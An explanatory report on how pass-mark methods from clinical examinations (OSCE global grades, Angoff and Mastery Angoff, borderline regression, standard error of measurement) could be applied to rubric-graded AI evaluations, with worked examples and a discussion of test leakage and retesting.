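# Setting pass marks for AI evaluations with methods from clinical examinations

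## Pass marks in clinical examinations and in AI evaluations

A pass mark is the score that separates a pass from a fail, and standard setting is a formal procedure for choosing it. Much of the literature calls the pass mark a "cut-score" or "minimum passing standard". Medical schools and licensing bodies have relied on such procedures for decades, because a doctor who only just passes will still treat patients. People who evaluate AI systems now face much the same choice. They give a system a professional task, have a second AI model mark the result against a list of criteria, and must then decide what score is good enough. Whether the clinical procedures can help them depends a good deal on how the marks are produced.

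### A station and an automated task

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates rotate through a circuit of short practical stations, and an examiner marks each performance. Harden and colleagues introduced the format in the 1970s. Rangiah (2026) recounts in *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* that examiners before then often judged a candidate on one patient, the "long case". Performance with one patient proved a poor guide to performance with the next.

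In a worked example from the University of Edinburgh's *OSCE Station Instructions* (2024), a medical student has five minutes with an actor playing Mr Jones, a 75-year-old who keeps falling. The student has to explain a "Get-up-and-Go" test (rise from the chair, walk to the wall, turn, come back, sit down), watch Mr Jones do it, and report the findings to the examiner. The actor lets his left foot drop as he walks, which is the abnormality the student should spot. If the student does not stay close, the actor sways as if about to fall backwards.

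The examiner circles marks on a sheet, with up to 2 for the introduction, 2 for explaining the purpose of the test, 4 for explaining its stages, 8 for conducting it safely, 10 for the report, and 10 discretionary marks for qualities such as rapport and organisation. The actor awards up to 4 more for the explanation. The total, out of 40, is the item score. At the foot of the sheet, the examiner also gives a global grade "regardless of total score". This is a single overall judgement of the performance, on a six-step scale from fail to excellent that includes two borderline grades.

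An invented case shows why anyone would want both. A student is charming, well organised and accurate, but takes no precautions against a fall. The marking rule caps the safety item at 2 of its 8 marks, so with full marks elsewhere this student would score 34 out of 40, or 85%, even though an examiner could reasonably fail the performance.

PLAB 2, the practical examination that the General Medical Council (GMC) sets for doctors who qualified outside the UK, has 16 stations of eight minutes each, according to the GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?* Its examiners mark three broad domains (data gathering, clinical management and interpersonal skills), whereas Edinburgh's mark a detailed list. They too add a separate judgement of unsatisfactory, borderline, satisfactory or good. After the examination, the GMC uses these judgements and all candidates' domain marks to calculate the station's pass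 mark, according to its *Understanding your results*. The judgement does not decide whether that candidate passes, and the examiner does not know the pass mark while marking.

Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), at the data company Surge AI, built *DAYJOB*, an automated counterpart to clinical examinations. Its 130 tasks in healthcare and finance resemble requests from a busy colleague. In one, an urgent-care clinician asks for help interpreting some lab results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial paralysis that usually resolves. The AI system gets the request and a folder of files, most of them irrelevant administrative forms. The clinician does not mention that the chart also records neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which together raise the possibility of a tear in an artery and hence a stroke.

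A rubric replaces the examiner's mark sheet. It lists criteria that the delivered work either meets or does not. In this task, one criterion is that the answer rules out the arterial tear before any discharge. The median healthcare task has 47.5 criteria. A model grader (a language model that marks an AI system's output, often called an "LLM judge" in the literature) opens the delivered files, recomputes values where necessary, and returns a verdict with reasons on every criterion. Other graders work on one criterion at a time. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of marking, instructs its grader to answer MET or UNMET, or to choose a third option when it cannot tell.

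Turning the verdicts into a pass or a fail takes two steps:

score = criteria met ÷ criteria in the rubric

pass if score ≥ pass mark

A hypothetical answer that meets 45 of 48 criteria scores 93.75%. It passes if the pass mark is 90%, which allows four misses, but fails if the pass mark is 95%, which allows two. In practice, the strongest configuration that Finley and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 24.7% of its healthcare attempts when a pass requires every criterion and 62.4% when it requires 90% of them, with the same answers and verdicts in both cases.

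Finley and colleagues report the stricter figure as their main result. They point out that their rubrics do not weight criteria by importance, so with a lower pass mark an answer can pass despite missing a decisive criterion. The same problem arose with Mr Jones's 85% student. But if an answer must meet every criterion, one trivial omission or one mistake by the grader can fail an otherwise excellent answer.

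Scores with partial credit are often much higher than rates of complete success. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade answers to business-school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit, but met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions.

The AI evaluation most similar to an OSCE station is probably *KlinikeBench*, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026). Clinicians wrote its 333 cases, a language model plays the patient, and the system under test has 32 turns to take a history, order investigations and record a diagnosis. A hidden scoring key lists what a proper assessment includes. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and satisfied the whole key in 29.4%. Unlike the Edinburgh mark sheet, which ends with an overall grade, neither *KlinikeBench* nor *DAYJOB* has a person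 or model grade the whole performance separately from the items.

### Relative and absolute standards

An examining body could avoid deciding what level of performance is required by using a relative standard, such as passing the top 60% of candidates. Whether someone passes then depends on how the other candidates perform. Under an absolute standard, everyone who reaches the required level passes, which might be all of the candidates or none. RCEM, the UK's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, tells candidates for its OSCEs that they could all pass. An absolute standard is the obvious choice for decisions about competence, because the ability of a cohort can change from year to year, and a relative standard would pass weaker candidates in a weak year.

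AI evaluation relies heavily on relative comparisons, such as leaderboards. The top-ranked configuration in *DAYJOB*'s healthcare ranking fails three in four attempts under the benchmark's own strict rule. Comparison with human professionals is more informative, but it is still relative. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports results from an OSCE in which human experts used case-specific rubrics to score AMIE, a medical AI system, and primary care physicians. For perception and examination, AMIE averaged 0.74 over video and the physicians 0.47. AMIE clearly did better, but the comparison cannot establish whether 0.74 is good enough.

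Those figures also show the problem with the most common absolute standard, a fixed percentage. The physicians' average would fall below a pass mark of 50%, probably more because the rubric is demanding than because the physicians lack competence. Tekian and Norcini (2015) argue in *Overcome the 60% passing score and improve the quality of assessment* that if two forms of an examination have the same pass mark but one is slightly harder, candidates who sit the easier form have an unfair advantage, and some of them may pass without being qualified. Examiners who know the pass mark in advance may also choose questions to suit it. A percentage describes how much of a particular test someone got right, so a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the test was. The same is true of 90% on a rubric, because its author decides how many easy criteria to include.

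Where a university requires a fixed pass mark, such as 60%, Tekian and Norcini suggest setting the pass mark with a standard-setting method and then rescaling the scores. If the method gives 54%, all scores are rescaled so that 54% becomes 60%. The GMC has no fixed pass mark. Its pass marks vary with the difficulty of the stations and can differ between two test centres on the same day.

### The borderline candidate

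If the percentage can change, something else has to fix the standard. Most standard-setting procedures in clinical examinations use a description of the borderline candidate, whose competence lies exactly at the standard. Tekian and Norcini describe a hypothetical student with a 50–50 chance of passing. RCEM asks examiners to have in mind a registrar (a doctor in specialty training) on the first day in post for its membership examination, and a consultant on the first day in post for its fellowship examination.

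The term "borderline" has a second use that causes confusion. The glossary of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* (2015) defines borderline candidates as those whose results happen to fall close to the pass mark. A strong candidate on a bad day can be borderline in that sense. In this report, the term always refers to competence.

*Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods, takes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane a distinction between the standard and the pass mark. The standard is a conceptual boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and the pass mark is the point on the score scale that represents it. Standard setting translates the standard into a pass mark, and this always involves judgement. Zieky and Perie say bluntly in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that no purely objective method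 exists and that there is no "true" pass mark for even the most careful panel to find. An examining body can choose qualified judges, train them, and document how they arrived at the number, which is more or less what people in this field mean by a defensible pass mark.

The procedures differ mainly in what the judges look at. In test-centred methods, they look at the test items. In the best known of these, the Angoff procedure, panellists estimate how likely a borderline candidate is to get each item right, and the average of their estimates becomes the pass mark. In examinee-centred methods, judges grade real performances, and the scores of those performances fix the pass mark. One such method, borderline regression, fits a line through the item scores and global grades of all the candidates at a station. The pass mark is the score on that line at the borderline grade.

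The practical weakness of the Angoff method is that panellists have to imagine a borderline candidate. In borderline regression, examiners watch real candidates, but the calculation needs a fair number of them. Rangiah reports that family medicine educators in South Africa validated borderline regression for their OSCE, but that a modified Angoff procedure now sets the standard for the small postgraduate cohorts there.

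Both weaknesses remain when the candidate is a language model, and the first may get worse. An experienced consultant has met dozens of new registrars and knows roughly what they can and cannot do. It is less clear who has a comparable picture of a barely adequate AI system, particularly when the systems Fang and colleagues tested are excellent at diagnosis but inconsistent in using the investigations a case requires.

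### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

Every score contains some error. The examiner may be a hawk or a dove, the candidate may have slept badly, or the stations may happen to suit one person and not another. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates and not error. It runs from 0, where the marks might as well be random, to 1. The standard error of measurement, or SEM, expresses the error in score points, as the typical size of the random error in one score:

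SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, a measure of how widely they spread. With an SD of 10 points and a reliability of 0.9, the SEM is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 points. A candidate whose true score is 60 would score between roughly 57 and 63 about two times in three.

Reliability and the standard error of measurement (SEM) behave differently, and people often quote only the reliability. Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates taking an examination with a reliability of about 0.9, then had the 1,565 who passed sit it again. Reliability fell to 0.70 because these candidates were much more alike, while the SEM rose only from 3.07 to 3.18 percentage points. Reliability therefore depends on the candidates as well as the test. Similarly,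 a rubric and grader that separate strong AI models from weak ones very reliably should look much less reliable when applied to five leading models of nearly equal ability, even though the quality of the marking is unchanged.

Tavakol and O'Brien (2022), in *Psychometrics for physicians*, explain the true score as the average a student would get if they took a test ten times with no memory of earlier attempts. Examining bodies cannot do this with a person, but it is routine with an AI system because each run can start afresh. Finley and colleagues ran every task five times. Repeated runs reveal chance variation in the answers and in the marking, but they cannot reveal severity, a grader's systematic tendency to mark low or high, because a grader that is too generous will be too generous on all five runs.

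Human experts scored AMIE. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer surgical oral-board cases, then had the same six models and three surgeons grade the answers. In *DAYJOB*, a model alone marks each attempt. This raises the question of whether a procedure built for human candidates and examiners can set a defensible pass mark when both are models. The answer depends largely on the global grade, which is the examiner's overall judgement. In borderline regression, these judgements set the standard and the item scores are used only to express it as a number, so a model acting as examiner would set the standard as well as give the marks.

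## Mastery standards and the Angoff procedure

A borderline candidate has, by definition, about an even chance of passing. That may be tolerable in a second-year written examination, because students still have years of tests ahead, but it is harder to accept when the next step is to treat a stroke with little supervision. Some medical educators have therefore raised the standard from a person who is only just competent to one who is ready for the next stage. This change affects both the question that a standard-setting panel has to answer and the training around the test.

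### A fixed standard and a variable time

Traditional training lasts for a fixed time, and trainees finish it at different levels. In mastery learning, trainees sit a test, practise with feedback, and sit the test again until they reach the pass mark. The time they need varies, but everyone who finishes has met the same standard.

This can be slow. Albin, Pergakis and colleagues (2023), in *Education Research*, describe an earlier mastery course on status epilepticus, a prolonged epileptic seizure. Every resident (a doctor in specialty training) eventually reached the pass mark, and the residents still showed the skill in a later simulation. But nearly half needed extra practice, and the first and last tests were 71 days apart on average.

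*Setting mastery learning standards* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2015) argues that standard setting has to change when a pass mark is meant to show mastery. The paper's "central inference" is that people who meet the standard will succeed in later training or practice. This prediction justifies the extra practice needed to reach the standard, and it also makes a mastery pass mark easier to check than an ordinary one. An ordinary pass mark expresses a panel's view of acceptable performance, and it is hard to say what would prove the panel wrong. If trainees reach a mastery pass mark and then struggle with real patients, the mark is too low or the test measures the wrong thing. If those who fall short do equally well later, the extra practice was probably a waste of time.

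Yudkowsky and colleagues think it can be more useful for mastery panels to know how people who went on to succeed at the next level had performed on the test than how previous candidates did overall, which is what standard setters often look at. They also argue that the marginally competent student is generally the wrong person for a mastery panel to imagine, and that some items are too important for a good total score to make up for failing them.

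"Mastery" needs a definition. Lineberry, Soo Park and colleagues (2015), in *Making the case for mastery learning assessments*, say course designers should state how much of the material a trainee must master and how long the skill should last. A trainee who passes but forgets half the material within months has met the standard only in a limited sense.

### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

A total score is compensatory, meaning that strong parts offset weak ones. A student who took no precautions with Mr Jones could therefore still score 85%. A conjunctive rule requires a pass on each named part, whatever the total. Yudkowsky and colleagues favour such rules for key areas of knowledge and skill, and for items that affect clinical outcomes. In Mr Jones's station, an examining body could require a minimum mark for conducting the test safely.

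Requiring trainees to pass every essential item means that more of them fail through bad luck or bad marking. Suppose a test has five essential items and a good trainee has a 95% chance of getting credit for each, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so good trainees fail nearly a quarter of their attempts. In a mastery course, a trainee who fails only has to practise some more, but failing a licensing examination may delay them by months.

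PLAB 2, the GMC's practical examination, combines a compensatory total with a second requirement. Between November 2016 and March 2020, candidates had to reach the overall pass mark and also pass at least 11 of the 18 stations. Homer (2023), in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, explains that a panel of 30 to 40 people, mostly senior clinicians, set this minimum. The rule limited how far a few excellent performances could make up for many failed stations. But the minimum stayed at 11 even when the stations got harder, a weakness it shared with any fixed percentage.

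Homer calculated the minimum number of stations by fitting a line through the candidates' total scores and the number of stations each had passed, then taking the number on that line at the overall pass mark. In one examination with 35 candidates, the line gave 9.7 stations, which he rounded to 10. Two candidates with enough marks overall would have failed because they had passed too few stations. Across 372 examinations with 18 stations each, the calculated minimum ranged from 10 to 13 and was 11 in 68% of them, so the clinicians' number suited the typical examination better than the others.

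In January 2024 the GMC replaced its fixed minimum number of stations passed, by then usually 10 out of 16, with a calculated one. The old rule of 11 out of 18 therefore no longer applies, but the change shows how much the minimum affects results. *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) analysed 32,234 candidate results from the following 22 months. The new minimum was 9 in about half of the 16-station examinations and 10 in nearly all the others. The pass rate was 63.7%, but would have been 59.0% under the fixed minimum. The choice of rule affected the result for 1,529 candidates, and all but seven of them benefited from the change.

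A station count is a fairly weak safeguard for patients, though, because it doesn't require candidates to pass any particular station. A candidate can do something dangerous in one station and still pass by doing well in the others. To prevent that, someone has to decide in advance which failures good performance elsewhere can't offset. *DAYJOB*'s strict rule avoids this decision by treating every criterion as essential.

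### The Angoff procedure step by step

Conjunctive rules still need a pass mark for each part. The Angoff procedure, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, is the usual way to set one for written tests. The GMC uses a modified form for PLAB 1, the multiple-choice examination taken before PLAB 2. Its panels aim to set the pass mark at the level of knowledge a doctor needs to practise safely in the second year after graduation.

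The panel begins by describing the borderline candidate. Angoff originally suggested considering a "minimally acceptable person". According to *Angoff anchor statements*, a review of the wording that panels use, others have since asked about candidates who are minimally competent, proficient or qualified. One medical school defined its minimally competent graduate as someone who "meets the standard by the smallest possible margin". This definition is circular unless the panellists already know where the standard is. A national group of UK medical schools asked instead about "just safe F1 doctors". F1 is the first year after graduation, and most panellists will at least have met doctors at that stage.

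Panellists may still picture very different candidates. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* adds that specialists on a panel may lack general knowledge or not know what candidates at a given level should have achieved. Training and practice items are meant to make these pictures more alike.

Each panellist then estimates the probability that the borderline candidate will answer each item correctly. Some people find this hard. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes the usual remedy, which is to imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would answer the item correctly.

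The rest is arithmetic. With n items and J panellists, and with pᵢⱼ as panellist j's estimate for item i:

pass mark = (1 ÷ J) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

The pass mark is the total of each panellist's estimates over all the items, averaged over the panellists. Dividing it by n, the number of items, gives the pass mark as a proportion of the test. Here is an invented example with three panellists and five questions on falls in older patients.

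| Item | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a dropped foot from a description | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Name the nerve most likely to be damaged | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pick the drug that raises the risk of falls | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Interpret a drop in blood pressure on standing | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Choose where to stand during a walking test | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
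| Total | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

The pass mark is 3.6 out of 5, or 72%, so a candidate needs four correct answers. Panellist C expects the most of a borderline candidate and alone would require all five. A panel with several members like C would make the examination much harder to pass, even with the same questions.

Panellists predict what the borderline candidate *would* do, not what a doctor *should* be able to do. A panellist may think that every doctor ought to know where to stand and still expect one borderline candidate in ten to get it wrong. Many modified versions of the procedure include a "reality check", in which panellists see data about past candidates before they settle on their estimates.

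### What Mastery Angoff changes

Mastery Angoff uses the same arithmetic as the traditional Angoff method, but panellists consider a different trainee. This trainee is well prepared for the next stage, or could perform safely with little or no supervision, whereas the traditional method uses a borderline candidate.

Albin and colleagues' study shows how much difference this makes, because the same panel answered both questions. Twelve senior doctors from six institutions reviewed the checklists for two simulated strokes. For every action, they estimated the percentage of "minimally competent" junior residents who would complete it, and the percentage of "well-prepared" ones who would. A minimally competent resident was "only borderline ready" to become a senior and probably still needed some supervision. A well-prepared resident was clearly ready and could be trusted to start appropriate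 care in many situations.

The pass marks for the two cases were 66% and 61% when based on a minimally competent resident, and 85% and 82% when based on a well-prepared one. Some of the actions appear below, with how often eight actual senior residents performed them in the second case.

| Action | Minimally competent (estimate) | Well prepared (estimate) | Senior residents (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
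| Find out when the patient was last well | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Give the clot-dissolving drug in the right dose | 54% | 85% | 44% |
| Promptly alert the team that removes clots | 55% | 83% | 100% |
| Score the extent of the damage on the brain scan | 33% | 66% | 6% |
| Give oxygen before inserting a breathing tube | 25% | 48% | 25% |

The thirteen junior residents took a one-day simulation course. At follow-up, nine of them reached the lower pass mark and none reached the mastery standard. Five of the eight seniors reached the lower mark and one reached the mastery standard.

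That one senior's result is hard to interpret. The hospital may have promoted people who were not ready, a problem mastery learning is meant to expose, or the twelve experts may have overestimated what a well-prepared resident would do in a makeshift classroom simulation. Finding out would require following the residents into practice to see whether those above 82% treated strokes better than those below, and even that would prove little with only eight people.

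The Angoff pass mark is the average score that the panel expects from the person it has in mind. If that person is well prepared, roughly half of well-prepared trainees will score below the pass mark on any one attempt. This is tolerable in a mastery course, where trainees can practise and try again, but the same pass mark would be difficult to defend in an examination with only one attempt.

Mastery Angoff also makes the reality check less useful, at least in theory. If most trainees get an essential item wrong, their training may be at fault, which is no reason to expect less of a well-prepared trainee. *Effect of Trainee Performance Data on Standard-Setting Judgments* (Prenner, McGaghie and colleagues, 2018) tested whether data on trainees' performance changed a panel's estimates. The examination had 35 questions on telemetry, the continuous monitoring of hospital patients' heart rhythms.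 Twelve experienced physicians made Mastery Angoff estimates for all the questions, then immediately made a new set knowing what percentage of 30 residents and 14 cardiology fellows had answered each question correctly in a pilot. None of those trainees had taken the telemetry course.

The physicians set the pass mark at 86.2% before they saw the data and 86.9% after (P = 0.23). Both require 31 correct answers out of 35. The residents had averaged 73% and the fellows 81%. With this pass mark, 28 of the 30 residents and all 14 fellows would have failed.

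The individual estimates moved more than the total because the changes largely cancelled out. Ten of the twelve physicians changed at least one estimate, and the changes tended to follow the trainees' results. Trainees had averaged 97.5% on the four questions where the estimates rose most and 49.5% on the four where they fell most. Estimates that had started near 100% hardly moved even when trainees had done badly, presumably because the physicians thought everyone must know those items.

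This is modest evidence that a mastery panel can keep to its estimates after seeing performance data. It is only modest because the physicians had just committed themselves to a first set of numbers, and no comparison group repeated the exercise without data. Prenner and colleagues also describe an experiment with panels for the US medical licensing examination, which used the ordinary Angoff question. Those panellists changed their estimates substantially when they saw performance data, even when the researchers had deliberately altered the figures.

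### Language models as panellists

Panels are expensive, and imagining the borderline candidate is hard. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) tried using language models instead. The candidates were 73 second-year students at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates, who sat 120 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biochemistry and genetics.

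Ten faculty members had two hours of training, practised on five other questions, and saw the students' previous grades. They then estimated how minimally competent students would do on each question, without discussing their estimates. Five language models received the grades, the questions with their answers, and a slide presentation on the Angoff method. Each model was prompted to act as a faculty expert and did the task once.

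| | 10 faculty members | 5 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 69.13% | 68.94% |
| Lowest and highest panellist | 59.23% and 81.21% | 66.18% and 72.15% |
| Variance due to items | 18.36% | 46.85% |
| Variance due to panellists | 16.40% | 2.64% |
| Remaining variance (panellist × item) | 65.25% | 50.51% |
| Φ | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Typical error of the pass mark | 2.33 points | 1.28 points |
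| Correlation with actual item difficulty | 0.437 | 0.552 |

The two means are close, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.21 to 2.91 points. After Kassab and colleagues adjusted both pass marks for measurement error, to 64.67% and 64.48%, exactly the same 52 students passed. Both pass marks require 78 correct answers on the 120-question test, so the identical results are not further evidence of agreement. Only 47 students passed under a different method, which derives the pass mark from the scores of the best students, so in this examination the choice of method mattered more than the choice between people and models.

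Φ (phi) needs more explanation. It is a reliability coefficient, but here the things to tell apart are the questions and not the students. It rises when a panel's average estimates distinguish easy questions from hard ones, and falls when panellists disagree:

Φ = item variance ÷ [item variance + (panellist variance + remaining variance) ÷ number of panellists]

With Kassab and colleagues' variances, Φ is 58.94 ÷ (58.94 + 26.21) for the faculty and 126.36 ÷ (126.36 + 28.67) for the models. The error terms, 26.21 and 28.67, are nearly the same, so the panel of five models was about as precise on each question as the panel of ten faculty members. The models' Φ is higher only because their estimates differed much more between easy and hard questions.

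Disagreements about single questions mostly average out over 120 questions, so the pass mark is affected more when some panellists give higher estimates across the whole test. Here the models did have a clear advantage. One faculty member would have set the pass mark at 59% and another at 81%, whereas the models' pass marks were within six points of each other.

The five models can agree with one another and still be wrong. If all five had set every estimate for the borderline student ten points too high, the panellist variance, Φ, the typical error and the correlation with item difficulty would be the same, because adding a constant to every estimate changes none of them. The typical error also depends on the assumption that the panellists are independent draws from a larger population, which may not be true of models trained on much the same text. Kassab and colleagues acknowledge that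 the models' agreement may partly reflect similarities in their training data and architecture, but their projection that 20 models would do even better depends on the same assumption of independence.

The best evidence against a large shared error is that the faculty arrived at almost the same mean, but everyone had seen the same grades, which may have pulled both groups towards the same answer. The correlations also compare the estimates, which concerned only borderline students, with the results of all 73 students. Kassab and colleagues did not test whether 0.552 is reliably higher than 0.437.

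When asked to define the borderline student after giving their estimates, the models gave different answers. Some described a learner who had the basics but struggled with more complex reasoning. DeepSeek picked out students whose grades were near the pass threshold. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, described no student and worked from the difficulty of the questions. These explanations may not reflect how the models produced their estimates. If they do, the agreement is stranger, because the five models settled on a similar pass mark while using different definitions of the borderline student. The journal has since published a letter on this topic by Kato (2026), *Interpreting the Minimally Competent Candidate in AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting*, and a reply from Kassab and colleagues.

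Anyone repeating the study would also have trouble telling which models it used. The abstract lists GPT-5.2, but the methods section lists GPT-5.4. The results table lists Med-PaLM 2, while the rest of the paper refers to MedGemma. The study ran each model only once, so it is also unknown whether the same model would give the same estimates twice.

Kassab and colleagues conclude that models can assist a panel under expert oversight, but do not recommend letting them set pass marks alone. That seems about right for a written examination of medical students, because teachers know this population well and the models' training data presumably contains a great deal about it.

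### An AI system as the candidate

When the candidate is an AI system, panellists have no familiar population to draw on, and any systems they got to know would soon be obsolete. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) reject a population of AI models as a reference point because rapid progress makes it too volatile.

Panellists could assume that a question most junior doctors find hard will also be hard for a model. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested how closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for models, using Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. For 828 questions, they compared the percentage of human candidates who answered correctly with the percentage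 of 12 AI configurations that did. The configurations were versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 with different settings and prompts.

The correlation between question difficulty for people and for models was 0.40. On 147 questions, fewer than half of the human candidates chose the right answer but all 12 model configurations did. This is partly because the models answered 93% of the questions correctly on average, against 62.5% for people, and when nearly every answer is right there is little variation left to correlate. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated results in which people and models shared a single scale of difficulty and the models had a uniform advantage. The simulation produced a correlation of 0.63 and about 51 questions that most people missed and every configuration answered correctly. The models' real results followed human difficulty less closely than the simulated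 ones, although all 12 configurations came from only two companies and each ran once.

They found no question that at least 80% of people got right and most configurations got wrong. So the mismatch in this material was in one direction only, with many questions unexpectedly easy for models. Questions with images were a partial exception, because the models did worse on them even when given the image.

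An Angoff panel that has human candidates in mind would give low estimates to those 147 questions, and each low estimate lowers the pass mark. An AI system would then easily answer those questions correctly. All 12 configurations would have passed even with a pass mark of 85%, which is far above the average human score.

If the pass mark represents what a just-safe doctor can do, a model that scores higher has outperformed that doctor on the test, however hard it found the questions. But it is harder to infer from the test how the model will do at the next stage. Examiners know roughly what mix of skills to expect from a doctor who scores 70%. A doctor who can answer difficult questions about rare diseases can almost certainly take a history and notice that a patient is getting worse, so examiners do not have to test everything. When the order of difficulty is different for a model, it can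 have the same score with different gaps, and its performance on the tested skills is no longer good evidence that it has the untested ones. This matters most for a mastery standard, because its purpose is to predict what happens next.

A panel can run an AI system 100 times on every item, which it cannot do with a human candidate. If the panel could agree that a particular system was borderline, it could measure that system's chance of success on each item instead of estimating it, and the Angoff pass mark would be the system's average score. The panel would still have to judge which system was only just good enough, and it could do so only by looking at the system's work.

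Romero and colleagues offer another way to replace the missing population. They describe each test question by the demands it makes, such as reasoning, comprehension or knowledge, on 18 scales. They then tie the levels of each scale to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the proportion of people who would answer correctly, and B is a base estimated from data. If B were 10, a question that one person in ten could answer would be at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand could answer would be at level 3. Few tests have results for the whole world, so a language model extrapolates from the people who took them. The data come from school assessments, such as the international PISA tests, and from research on cognitive ability. The paper reports low errors for the best version of the method when its extrapolations were checked against known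 groups.

A panel could use these scales to describe a borderline AI system more precisely than "minimally competent". It might specify level 4 in medical knowledge and level 3 in reasoning, for example, then use each item's demands to estimate the system's chance of answering it correctly. Romero and colleagues do not set pass marks, so this would extend their idea. They find that current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other dimensions, and separate levels would help the panel account for that unevenness.

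Such a scale would still be only a partial answer, because it describes how rare an ability is among people but not how much of it a task requires. The world's population is also an odd reference group for clinical work, since nearly everyone would fail and the interesting differences are between doctors. Using a language model to fill in missing human results raises the same concern as Kassab and colleagues' panel, that the model's errors may be systematic and hard to see.

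### Retesting and training on the test

Mastery learning depends on retesting, which is safe only if a higher score shows that the trainee has improved. A candidate with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five (1 − 0.8⁵), without learning anything. A review of PLAB published by the GMC raises the same concern, that unsafe candidates may eventually pass by chance or because they have become familiar with the material. Lineberry and colleagues list repeated retesting among the threats to the validity of mastery assessments.

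Medical educators can reduce the problem by testing the same skill with different questions. Prenner and colleagues divided their 71 telemetry questions into two tests of equal content and difficulty, one for before the course and one for after. Albin and colleagues used a different stroke case for their follow-up. A trainee who remembers the first case will have some advantage with the second, but will still need to know how to treat a stroke.

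Both problems are much worse for an AI system. A developer can run a test thousands of times, try different prompts or versions, and report the best result. If the questions are public, they may also end up in the training data, whether or not the developer intends it. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite studies that found leakage of test items as high as about 92%, and others in which scores fell after researchers rewrote the items. Their own examinations dated from January 2026, but they still could not rule out that the models had seen the questions or similar material.

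A model that has memorised the answers will meet any pass mark, and its score predicts nothing about the next stage. But training towards a test can be legitimate. A developer who finds that a system misses drug interactions, and trains it on thousands of new cases until it stops missing them, has done roughly what a mastery course does. Evaluators can tell the difference by testing the system on items it cannot have seen. If it improves as much on these as on the old items, it has probably acquired the skill, whereas a rise in the old score alone means it has learned only how to pass the original test.

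An evaluator who wants a mastery standard for AI systems would therefore need a supply of unpublished items, a fresh set for each attempt, and a record of all attempts, including failures. Detailed feedback helps a trainee learn, but telling a developer exactly which criteria an answer missed gives away part of the test. Each new set of items also needs its own pass mark, because one set may be harder than another. A new round of Angoff estimates can provide that mark for human candidates, but for AI systems the panel would again have to estimate difficulty for a kind of candidate it does not know.

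A pass may not stay valid, even if it was fair when awarded. Lineberry and colleagues want a stated period over which mastery should hold, because human trainees forget. An unchanged model keeps its abilities, but its developer can replace it overnight under the same product name, so a pass has to apply to a particular version.

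## Borderline regression step by step

Examiners using borderline regression do not have to imagine a borderline candidate, but the resulting pass mark depends on who sat the examination and how the examiners used the grades.

### One station, five candidates

To calculate the pass mark, the examining body converts the global grades to numbers. In PLAB 2, unsatisfactory is 0, borderline is 1, satisfactory is 2 and good is 3. The examining body plots each candidate as a point, with the grade on the horizontal axis and the item score on the vertical axis, then fits a least-squares line. This is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The height of the line at the borderline grade is the station's pass mark.

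A least-squares line always passes through the mean grade and the mean score, so the pass mark can be written as:

pass mark = mean score + slope × (borderline grade − mean grade)

slope = Σ(grade − mean grade)(score − mean score) ÷ Σ(grade − mean grade)²

The slope is the number of extra marks that go with one extra grade. Here is an invented station with five candidates, graded using the PLAB 2 grades.

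| Candidate | Global grade | Item score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (borderline) | 11 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 15 |
| D | 3 | 19 |
| E | 2 | 12 |

The mean grade is 2 and the mean score is 14. Only A and D have grades that differ from the mean, so only they affect the slope. A is one grade and three marks below the mean, which contributes 3, and D is one grade and five marks above it, which contributes 5. The slope is (3 + 5) ÷ (1 + 1) = 4, and the pass mark is 14 + 4 × (1 − 2) = 10.

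Borderline regression counts as an absolute standard even though it uses the cohort's own results. A stronger cohort has a higher mean score but also a higher mean grade, and the two offset each other in the formula. This works only if the examiners keep to the same standard and don't grade candidates against one another.

The examining body repeats the calculation for every station and adds up the station pass marks. Some bodies then add a safety margin to the total. Dwyer, Wright and colleagues (2016), in *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, added one standard error of measurement (SEM), which raised the pass mark of an orthopaedic OSCE from 53% to 56%.

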